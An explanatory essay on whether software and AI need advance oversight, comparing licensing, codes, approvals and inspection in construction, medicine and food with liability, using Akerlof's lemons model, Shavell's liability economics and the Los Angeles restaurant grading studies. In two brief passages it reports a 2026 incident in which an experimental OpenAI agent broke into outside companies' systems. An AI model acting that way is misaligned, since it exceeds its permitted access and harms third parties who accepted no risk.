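# Licensing, codes and inspection for software: the comparison with construction, medicine and food safety

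## The argument and the kinds of oversight it compares

Governments oversee some kinds of risky work in advance, through licenses, codes, approvals and inspections, and leave other kinds to customers and courts. In the United States, structural engineering gets advance oversight and most programming does not. A structural engineer signs finished building plans and stamps them with a personal seal, as California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 6735* (2023) requires for any civil engineering plans that go out for construction. The seal certifies that the engineer did the work or had charge of it, according to national model rules quoted by CSI (2024), a construction industry association. Under one state rule in a survey by the law firm Baker Donelson, the engineer also "accepts responsibility" for the documents. Programmers do not seal their work, and *Software Malpractice in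 the Age of AI* notes that since 1989 American courts have almost always declined to hold software engineers to the professional standards they apply to doctors, lawyers and architects.

Some engineers, legal scholars and AI researchers now argue that powerful software, including AI, needs the kind of oversight long used in construction, medicine and food safety. One is the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that AI is "less regulated than sandwiches", because a New York sandwich shop needs a health inspector's visit before its first sale and an AI model needs no such inspection. In July 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he extended the comparison to cars and medicines. The comparison groups together forms of oversight that work differently, and a good argument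 for inspecting kitchens may not support licensing cooks.

### The tools

A license is legal permission that a person or company must have to practice or sell. Laws that reserve a job for license holders are called occupational licensing. Certification is a statement by some body that a person or product meets a standard, and those without it may still work or sell. Registration requires less. Under the definition in the National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), people give the state their name, address and services before they start work, and do not have to prove any training.

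Official titles often misuse these words. The National Governors Association points out that a "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home actually holds a license, because nobody may do the job there without the credential. Programmers' certificates are voluntary. In 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Will I need a license or certification for my job?* (2016), about 22 percent of employed Americans held a license, while nearly 9 percent of workers in computer and mathematical jobs had a certification but no license. Those certifications were often for a particular programming language or vendor's product.

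According to the National Governors Association, Nebraska considers a license the right tool only under four conditions. The work must be able to harm the public enough to justify a license, and practitioners must be too independent for anyone to supervise closely. The law must be able to define the work clearly, and most of the work must not be things that ordinary people do anyway. Some programming meets the first condition, but programming fits the others less well, since many programmers answer to managers and many amateurs write code.

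A building code is a set of legally binding minimum rules for design and construction. It can require a result, such as withstanding a 100-mile-per-hour wind, or a means, such as a brick facing, according to slides on a security website of the engineers' association IEEE. A local building office issues a permit for a particular project after checking the plans against the code. That check is separate from the engineer's license. Idaho DOPL's *IPELS Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026) gives the state board's opinion that an unlicensed plans examiner may comment on anything in the documents but may not practice engineering.

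Approval before release means that nobody may sell or deploy a product until an authority has judged evidence of its safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for new medicines, and the Federal Aviation Administration does it for aircraft designs, where it is called "type certification". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance (2025)* takes both agencies as models for overseeing frontier AI, the most capable models of their time. Software is mostly copies, and an approval covers every copy of a product, whereas a building permit covers one structure on one site.

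Process control is oversight of how a firm makes a product. It relies on a written plan, records and inspection instead of testing every finished item. American meat and poultry plants work under such a system. Each firm must identify the hazards in its own production, set limits at the points where it can control them, and keep records that government inspectors may read. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains that the firm needs no advance approval of its plan. Inspectors can still fault the plan later. Inspection checks whether someone is following a rule, so it needs a standard, such as a code or a plan.

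Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

### Two questions that sort them

Every tool described here except liability acts mainly before harm occurs, so all makers bear its cost, whether or not their work would have hurt anyone. Liability costs a firm much less until something goes wrong, but it still has an effect beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. One of the main disputes is how strong that reason is for software makers.

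Oversight tools also differ in whether they regulate a person, a company, a product or a process, and this determines what a regulator can stop. For example, refusing a permit stops a building but lets its engineer keep working. Revoking the engineer's license does not remove a bad building that already exists. Coglianese and Lazer draw a related distinction, sorting rules by whether government intervenes in a firm's planning, its actions or its output.

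| Tool | Before or after harm | What it binds | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Before | Person or company | A physician's state license |
| Certification | Before, but voluntary | Person or product | A specialist's board certification |
| Registration | Before | Person or company | A building contractor's entry on a state list |
| Code | Before | Product | Minimum wind resistance for a house |
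| Permit | Before | Product (a single project) | A city's permission to build on a plot |
| Approval before release | Before | Product (every copy) | FDA review of a new drug |
| Process control | Before | Process | A meat plant's written hazard plan |
| Inspection | Mostly before | Whatever the underlying rule binds | A health inspector's visit to a kitchen |
| Liability | After | Person or company | Damages for a botched operation |

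Public argument about AI often confuses these kinds of oversight. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers may volunteer new models for federal review before release. The order disclaims any licensing, permitting or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute's Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, both say the administration has created a licensing system anyway. Londoño describes something closer to approval before release, since the government held back particular models. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the Ban Superintelligence Act as creating permits, but a laboratory would need one to work on advanced AI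 at all, which makes the permit a company license.

### The argument in five premises

Advocates rarely set the whole argument out in order. Put together from its usual parts, it runs:

1. Software can gravely harm people who cannot protect themselves.
2. Buyers cannot judge its safety.
3. Liability deters too little.
4. Oversight before harm has made buildings, food and medicine safer at a bearable cost.
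5. What made that oversight work exists for software too, or people can build it.

There is little reason to stop anyone in advance unless they could gravely harm people who cannot protect themselves. Otherwise, a refund or a bad review is enough. The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma (2025) gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced in the first months of Covid-19 to help with diagnosis, care and forecasting. Developers built, tested and deployed some of them within four weeks. Researchers who later evaluated the tools found basic errors in their training and testing and judged none of them ready for real patients, but hospitals were already using them on patients who had not chosen to take that risk. Democracy Now! reported a 2026 incident in which an experimental OpenAI agent broke into the systems of companies, which had not chosen to take a risk either. But a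 great deal of software could never do damage on this scale, so the argument, even if sound, covers only part of the industry.

If buyers could tell safe software from unsafe, they could pay extra for the safe kind, and certification would be enough. Sharma thinks they cannot, because it is so hard to see how an AI system works. That is a reason for advance oversight, but Sharma says regulators cannot see inside these systems either, which leaves them with a poor basis for approving or refusing a product. Sharma would therefore put the duty on the engineers, who make the design decisions.

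Buyers' ignorance would matter less if makers expected to pay for all the harm they caused. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide between liability and safety regulation:

- whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk
- whether those who cause harm could pay for it in full
- whether anyone would sue them
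- what each system costs to run

There is little case for licenses and approvals where makers know the risks best, can pay damages and expect lawsuits. In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, regulation falls short because regulators know too little about risk, liability falls short because some makers escape lawsuits or cannot pay, and using both generally does better than either alone. The premise therefore requires only that liability leave a gap large enough to be worth the cost of regulating.

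The premise about buildings, food and medicine is really several claims about the past, since each industry uses its own mix of tools. Food inspection may have been worthwhile and medical licensing not, or the reverse. Londoño expects pre-approval of AI to bring politicization, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sharma, who favors licensing, accepts that it can lead to anticompetitive practices. If harms like these have outweighed the benefits in the older industries, a faithful copy of their oversight for software would not be worthwhile either.

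Even if all of this holds, the same tools might not protect anyone from software. The argument is an analogy, which Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines as a similarity where the same system of relations holds between different sets of things, whether or not the things resemble each other. By that definition, programs don't have to resemble buildings physically, but an inspector must be able to stand in the same relation to both, with a settled design to examine, a rule to compare it with and the power to halt the work. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the use of analogies to generate ideas from their use to justify conclusions. Without the premise that these tools would transfer to software, the comparison with buildings can only generate ideas. It gives a reason to investigate a building code for software, but not to expect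 one to work. If the premise is false, software could end up with licenses and approvals that cost as much as those in the other fields without protecting anyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether these kinds of oversight would transfer to software. In New York, a licensed engineer must direct any change to a sealed engineering document, add a seal and describe the change, according to the New York State Education Department's *Professional Seals and Signatures*. Software changes constantly, and the engineer Pete Warden lists this among several obstacles in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, though he argues for more oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and judged the top two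 not yet feasible in January 2026, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The claim that people can build such oversight for the most capable AI is therefore partly a forecast.

Inspection looks more promising for ordinary security flaws. In *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, the security researcher Carl Landwehr argues that automated tools can already check programs for whole classes of known weaknesses, much as a building inspector checks for known hazards. He would leave out any requirement that only intensive expert review could satisfy, because there would be too few reviewers.

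### Where the dispute lies

Governments already oversee some software in advance. Landwehr names flight control and nuclear plant controls. Minimize Regret's *Code Responsibly* (2023), a post on a personal blog, adds medical devices and suggests that regulators stepped in because faulty hardware endangers lives so directly. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky (2023), in *Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything*, argues that calls for separate AI rules overlook how much regulation already applies to software inside other products. Advance oversight of software is therefore possible, but it does not guarantee safety. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Should We Do to Prevent Software From Failing?* recounts how Boeing, in one of the most closely overseen industries, faced scrutiny over whether software design flaws contributed to two fatal 737 Max crashes.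 The current dispute is about business systems, online platforms and general-purpose AI models, which belong to no single regulated product.

The people in this argument fall into roughly four camps. The first, which includes Sharma, wants only licensed engineers to build commercial AI products, a proposal that an essay in Lawfare distinguishes from licensing AI companies. The second wants products to need approval, under what Tegmark calls "an FDA for AI". In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing future models only once they are proven safe, like a drug, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The third wants stronger liability, so that developers expect to pay for more of the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insuring against those payments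 would also lead frontier developers to take more care. The fourth would leave safety to markets and voluntary standards, and thinks government vetting does more damage than it prevents. Londoño's position is close to this one, but he would have Congress set narrow limits on significant risks.

Many people belong to more than one camp, or to none. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has suggested licensing graduates the way architects are licensed and inspecting some products the way buildings are inspected, according to DataIQ's *Regulate AI architecture says professor*. In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of licensing but doubted that it was feasible. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US senators were negotiating a draft bill in September 2026 that would put a duty of care on AI companies,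 let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

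## Why buyers and markets may get too little safety

Leaving software safety to markets depends on buyers rewarding it. They may not, either because they cannot tell which software is safe or because unsafe software hurts people other than the buyers.

### Buyers who cannot tell good from bad

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explained what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a secure program is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $80 to make, while an insecure one is worth $30 and costs $20. Half of the makers offer each kind, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A buyer will therefore pay at most $65, the average of $100 and $30. That does not cover the cost of a secure program, so its makers leave the market. Buyers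 learn that only insecure programs remain, and the price falls to $30 or less. Nobody makes secure programs, even though each would be worth $20 more to a buyer than it costs to make.

If more than about 71 percent of programs were secure, buyers would pay over $80 and the secure makers could stay in the market. But any of them could save $60 by switching to the insecure version and still get the same price, so the market may not stay mostly secure.

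In Akerlof's used-car model, the market collapses. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2 units, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At any price, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than that to them, so the average car on sale is worth half the price to its owner and three quarters of the price to a buyer. Nobody buys, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

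The market fails in this way only if sellers know more than buyers. In Akerlof's model, trade continues if both sides are equally unsure about each car. Software makers often don't know which flaws remain in their own code. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, of which a well-funded defender finds 100,000 in a year while a part-time attacker finds one. The chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug is 10 percent. But makers know how hard they looked for flaws and buyers don't, so a maker who looks harder cannot easily charge more for it.

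### What a minimum standard gains and costs

A minimum standard can fix this market by banning insecure programs. Buyers then know that everything on sale is secure and will pay up to $100, so the secure makers return. Suppose there are 100 makers, half of each kind, each selling one program. Without the standard, only the 50 insecure programs sell, for a total gain of $500, counted as their value to buyers minus their cost. With it, the 50 secure programs sell instead, and the gain is $1,000, or more if other makers upgrade. Enforcement costs reduce that gain, and if checking costs more than $10 per secure program, people are worse off than they would be without the standard.

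The ban also hurts buyers who wanted the cheap version. A hobbyist with nothing worth stealing might value the insecure program at $30 and the secure one at only $40. After the ban the hobbyist gets neither, because no maker can sell a secure program for $40.

In 1979 the economist Hayne Leland found that such standards make people better off in some markets but are not generally the best possible remedy. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, the standards work better where quality is cheap to provide, and Leland acknowledged that certification would probably work better still. Leland also found that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that lemons markets are a general phenomenon but concluded that they do not by themselves justify a minimum standard or a license.

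In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman preferred certification to licensing. A certificate informs customers without taking away their choice, and Friedman expected trades to use licensing to keep out competitors. The free-market Fraser Institute's *Policy Analysis* (2022) illustrates the argument with New York State's barbers, who need 53 days of training. In the software example, a certificate that buyers trust lets both kinds of program sell at their own prices. The total gain is $1,500 before the cost of certifying, more than under the ban, and the hobbyist keeps the cheap program.

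In Berk and van Binsbergen's model in *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions*, a minimum standard lowers overall welfare because it reduces the supply of skill. Disclosure raises welfare and also increases what skilled professionals earn, so they have reason to disclose voluntarily. A standard has the opposite effect in the software example because the good makers had already left the market and the standard brought them back. Whether a standard helps therefore depends partly on whether careful makers are actually leaving the market, which cannot be determined from theory alone.

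### Harm to people who bought nothing

Friedman's case for certification is strongest when a bad choice hurts only the person who made it. He recognized that a physician's bad treatment could start an epidemic and harm people who had never dealt with that physician. Insecure software can also harm outsiders. In early 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson reports the economist Hal Varian's point that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The companies that OpenAI's experimental agent broke into in 2026 were also outsiders.

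Even a fully informed buyer may choose the program that endangers someone else, so better information does not solve this problem. Suppose each insecure program in the example also does $15 of damage to strangers. The totals below leave out the costs of certification and enforcement.

| Arrangement | Programs sold | Gain to makers and buyers | Gain after harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers cannot tell | 50 insecure | $500 | −$250 |
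| Trusted certificate | 50 secure, 50 insecure | $1,500 | $750 |
| Minimum standard | 50 secure | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With these numbers, the ban is better than the certificate if each insecure program does more than $10 of harm to outsiders. Certification is still better for a program that can harm only its user. This is a reason to base mandatory standards on the harm a program can do to outsiders, rather than apply them to all software.

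Anderson traces much bad security to cases where the people who could prevent a failure are not the ones who suffer from it. When an American bank customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, for example, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so banks there grew careless. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

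Competition can make the problem worse. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it hard to switch, so the company that gets into a market early may keep it. Anderson sums up the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" and calls it perfectly rational. The owner of a new platform must also attract outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder, so the owner has a reason to leave security out and let users deal with the resulting problems.

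Anderson's account rests on economic reasoning and cases from 2001 and earlier. It explains why buyers might not reward security, but it does not measure how much more they pay when they can see how secure a product is.

### How sellers can earn trust without a law

Akerlof did not conclude that every such market fails, and sellers and buyers have found several ways around the problem. The most obvious is a guarantee. In the software example, the maker of a secure program could charge $90 and promise to pay the buyer $75 if the program proves insecure. The maker of an insecure program who copied the offer would keep only $15 and lose money on every sale. But a guarantee works only if someone discovers the flaw, the buyer can prove it, and the maker can pay.

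Reputation is another remedy. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, and that chain restaurants cluster on highways, where few customers know the local choices. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009) that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to keep clean, though franchised branches tended to free-ride on the chain's good name. The share of repeat customers also mattered. Yet hygiene still improved significantly when restaurants had to post inspection grades, so reputation had not fully solved the problem. It may do less for software, because retaliation is hard for customers who cannot easily switch products, and a hidden flaw may do no visible damage for years.

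Private laboratories can also vouch for a product. UL, an American testing company, lets electrical goods that pass its tests carry its mark. This approach can go wrong in security evaluation. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. Anderson argues that this leads vendors to shop for the laboratory that will ask the fewest questions. A laboratory could in theory lose its license for lax work, but Anderson found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the half a dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. Anderson and Tyler Moore reported in a later paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), that some evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than random ones.

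Even an honest laboratory may apply too low a standard. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who can choose which test to take and whether to publish the result. In this model, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market, and a planner could improve the outcome by making the test harder to pass. An industry may also police itself, but according to *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* (Gehrig and Jost, 1995), its incentive to do so weakens as monitoring gets more expensive and the number of members grows. By that reasoning, self-regulation is more likely to work for the few companies that build frontier AI than for the many thousands that write apps, provided that the AI companies can monitor one another cheaply.

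Large purchasers have the strongest reason to check products carefully, since they will suffer if a product fails. Before the Common Criteria, the US government used a standard called the Orange Book and did its own evaluations of the products it would rely on, which Anderson counts as a virtue of the older scheme. But large purchasers are not always careful. Anderson also describes managers who knowingly buy inferior products from big-name suppliers because they won't be fired if something goes wrong.

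### A test of disclosure in Los Angeles restaurants

If the problem is that buyers don't know which products are safe, a government can inspect products and publish the results without banning anything. Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known trial. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within weeks the county voted for grade cards, and from January 16, 1998, inspectors issued one after every inspection: an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and a card with the bare score for anything lower. The county already inspected restaurants, but now diners could see the results in the window. Each city in the county decided whether and when to make posting mandatory.

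The change was sudden and came on different dates in different cities, which allowed a comparison. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection scores, tax records of restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. Their main sample covered 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Mandatory cards raised inspection scores by 5.3 percent on average, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. With mandatory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at A-grade restaurants and 0.7 percent at B-grade ones, and fell by 1 percent at C-grade ones.

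Higher scores do not prove that kitchens were cleaner. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to help restaurants that fell just short. They therefore compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and admissions for illnesses that usually come from food with those for other digestive disorders. They estimated that mandatory cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

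Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grading, and officials or commentators cited that figure in 61 percent of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, they reproduced the original estimate and then showed that it was unreliable.

Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of illness that California law requires. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994 and 1995 and then fell across the region. In 1998 the salmonella rate dropped by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by about 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which had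 not introduced grades. When they ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had adopted grading that year, they found an "effect" of about the same size there.

The model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for foodborne illness and for other digestive disorders followed the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. When Ho and colleagues corrected this and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the effect vanished. When they compared it with the rest of the state, the correction alone cut the estimate by about a third, and the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant once they also counted campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning.

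Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to central and northern California, though not significantly relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have benefited its neighbors too. Handan-Nader and Ho answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019) that such a benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually, as inspectors worked through more than 20,000 restaurants. Instead, it appeared in the model's estimates across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. The outbreak is the more likely explanation. Jin and Leslie accepted, however, that estimates with the statistical correction were more trustworthy.

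The reanalysis does not show whether grading prevents illness elsewhere. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports a favorable study that compared salmonella illnesses in the city with those in the rest of the state. Like the California comparison, this one could be wrong if something other than grading changed in only one of the two places.

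### Labels for software

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which are encouraging for software labels. Diners had ignored hygiene when they could not see it, but they responded once restaurants displayed a trusted grade in the window. Online notices can have a similar effect. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with Yelp and the city of San Francisco in which posting hygiene scores cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent, relative to higher-scoring ones. A special alert on the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. A warning that appears before someone installs a program might therefore work better than a report that buyers must look up.

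But a label that changes what people buy may still not make them safer. Restaurants and inspectors both had reason to aim for a score of 90. In a Stanford GSB article (2005), Leslie raised this concern about more complex products, using health insurers as the example. Insurers might change their behavior to earn a better grade even if the criteria were poor, and customers might not agree on what a good grade should mean. Software has both problems, because its makers would have reason to aim for whatever the label measured, and a hospital and a game player need different things from a program.

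A carefully written program can contain a flaw from a component that thousands of other programs share, just as a clean kitchen can serve eggs contaminated at the ranch. A software label would therefore have to cover the supplied parts as well as the maker's own work. One bad component could also cause a wave of break-ins unrelated to the label, so anyone evaluating a labeling scheme should count actual break-ins over many years and compare products exposed to the same wave.

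Labels also require inspections, and Los Angeles relied on about 75,000 of them in 2003, according to Transparency Policy, a website on disclosure rules. For software labels, a laboratory would have to recheck a program whenever it changed. The automated checks that Landwehr proposes would make rechecking easier, but only for known kinds of weakness.

If labels were voluntary, a software buyer could not tell whether a product lacked one because its maker was careless or because its maker was too well known to need one. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of voluntary restaurant grades, found that the better A-grade restaurants often did not display their grades, apparently because they felt no need to prove themselves. Mandatory labels would remove that ambiguity, but they would still inform only the buyer. The owner of a website under attack cannot choose the software on the computers attacking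 it. A label on that software would protect the website only if the computers' owners acted on it for the sake of strangers, and Varian doubted they would spend even a dollar to do so.

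## Why the threat of lawsuits may deter too little

Unlike a label, liability can protect people who never bought the product, because it gives a company a reason to avoid harming them even if its customers don't care. Economists have worked out how that incentive weakens when victims don't sue or companies can't pay. Research on medicine and food gives some idea of how often victims don't sue.

### When lawsuits work better than rules

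For everyday accidents, Shavell's four considerations (knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and running costs) mostly favor liability. Shavell gives the example of someone who chops down a backyard tree that lands on a neighbor's garage. No agency could know much about the danger from that tree. The neighbor knows whom to sue, and the person who cut down the tree can usually afford to pay for the damage.

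The threat of a lawsuit may deter too little when an accident can cost more than the owner has, as a hotel fire or a collapsed dam can. It may also deter too little when victims can't trace the cause of their harm. A person with lung cancer may never find out whether it came from a workplace, medical X-rays or neither. Regulators can easily understand some risks, such as the danger of driving explosives through a tunnel, and some precautions, such as pasteurizing milk. Shavell suggested that the law's actual division of labor between courts and regulators roughly follows these differences among risks, though interest groups also influence it.

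Liability has lower running costs than inspection, because courts act only after someone gets hurt, while inspectors must be paid every year. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* considers lawsuits better suited to very unlikely events. But each lawsuit is expensive. Estimates cited in *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) put legal fees, litigants' time and other costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

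### How the incentive shrinks

In Shavell's model, x is the amount a company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for everyone together minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)h

At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The company, however, counts only the harm it will have to pay for. If q is the chance that it has to pay after an accident, and a is the value of its assets, it minimizes:

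x + q·p(x)·min(h, a)

A company cannot lose more than it has, so the formula uses min(h, a), the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. If the company is certain to have to pay and can afford to, the two formulas are the same and it takes the right amount of care, but otherwise it takes too little.

Suppose a flaw in a program could do $1 billion of harm to strangers, and $10 million of extra testing would cut the chance of this from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The testing would prevent $15 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the company has only $400 million in assets and an even chance of escaping a lawsuit. Testing would reduce its own expected losses by only $3 million (half of 1.5 percent of $400 million), so it skips the testing.

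| Company's assets | Chance it has to pay | What the testing saves it | Worth $10 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or more | 100% | $15 million | Yes |
| $400 million | 100% | $6 million | No |
| $1 billion or more | 50% | $7.5 million | No |
| $400 million | 50% | $3 million | No |
| $800 million | 80% | $9.6 million | No |

Either weakness alone is enough to stop the company from testing, and milder weaknesses can have the same effect when combined, as the last row shows. If the company had $800 million in assets and was certain to pay, or had ample assets and an 80 percent chance of paying, testing would save it $12 million and it would test. If it had $800 million in assets and an 80 percent chance of paying, it would not test.

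A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full the damages a court could award. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such companies may also take on projects they should not. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the program in the software example would earn $12 million before any spending on testing. Releasing it untested would cause $20 million of expected harm, while testing it first would bring the total for testing and remaining harm to $15 million. Both figures exceed $12 million, so the program should stay off the market. But the company with $400 million and an even chance of escaping liability expects to pay only $4 million in damages, so it releases the program untested and expects to make $8 million.

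These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Testing then removes the whole expected payment instead of reducing it. For the company that has $400 million and is certain to face a lawsuit, the saving rises from $6 million to $8 million. For the rich company with an even chance of escape, it rises from $7.5 million to $10 million, exactly the cost of testing. The negligence rule strengthens the incentive to test, but a court must determine how much testing was enough and how much the company did.

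### Why rules alone would go wrong too

A regulator could order the testing and forbid the sale of untested programs, which would work on companies with few assets as well as on rich ones. But suppose some companies make similar programs that could do only $100 million of harm, and the regulator cannot tell which companies they are. At each of these safer companies, testing costs $10 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm, a waste of $8.5 million. Testing at a dangerous company produces a net gain of $5 million. The order therefore does more good than harm only if at least 63 percent of the companies are dangerous. Liability alone would leave the dangerous programs untested, but it would not make the safer companies waste money on testing.

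Regulators can avoid much of this waste if they can sort software by how much harm it could do, for instance by whether it runs a hospital or a game. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot do this and must set one standard for everyone. In his numerical example, an accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the person responsible. The best single standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care, which is the right amount for someone who would cause $55,000 of harm. Anyone who would cause less harm than that spends too much on care, and anyone who would cause more spends too little.

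Shavell compared this standard with liability for people with different assets and chances of facing a lawsuit:

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard when combined with liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When the threat of lawsuits is fairly strong, the best policy is to use both liability and regulation, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. People who pose more risk spend more than the standard requires to avoid damages, so the standard only has to raise the care of those who would otherwise do very little. When the threat is weak, nobody does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing to safety and the standard has to be as strict as it would be without lawsuits. Shavell's argument for using both is therefore weakest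 for companies that could do far more harm than they could pay for.

Shavell also considered a regulator who knows more about a danger than companies, which have to guess. Regulation can correct the mistake if companies underestimate the danger, but if they overestimate it, liability may already make them more careful than necessary, and it can be best to set no standard. The case for regulating AI therefore depends partly on whether developers underestimate the danger and whether the government knows more about it than they do.

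### How rarely victims sue

In the software example the company had an even chance of escaping a lawsuit. Doctors and food companies have had much better odds. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events* (Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) compared malpractice claims with hospital records for 31,429 randomly chosen patients who had stayed in New York State hospitals during 1984. Reviewers judged that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients. Eight of them filed claims, or about 1.5 percent after weighting to represent the whole state. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 3.2 percent.

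Statewide, the researchers estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. The chance that a negligent injury led to a claim was even lower than this ratio suggests, because most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. This mismatch weakens deterrence further, because the threat of a lawsuit gives doctors less reason to be careful if careful doctors are sued too.

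Lawsuits over food poisoning appear to be rarer still. Buzby and Frenzen (1999), in *Food Safety and Product Liability*, estimate that fewer than one in 10,000 American cases reach litigation. Firms paid compensation in 56 percent of the 294 cases they examined, and the median payment was $2,000 before legal fees.

Victims of foodborne illness who took their cases to a jury usually lost. *Product Liability and Microbial Foodborne Illness* (Buzby, Frenzen and Rasco, 2001) reviewed 175 jury trials resolved between 1988 and 1997. *Juries Award Higher Amounts for Severe Foodborne Illnesses* (Buzby and Frenzen, 2004) reports that plaintiffs won 55 of them. The median award to the winners was $25,560, and two cases accounted for 51 percent of all the money awarded. Plaintiffs did better in cases that involved a death, winning four of six.

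Jury trial results probably understate what food companies pay to resolve claims. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service reports that perhaps 95 percent of claims end in confidential settlements, and that these may include the strongest claims. Nobody knows how much companies pay in total. The secrecy also weakens deterrence, because other companies don't see how much a competitor's carelessness cost.

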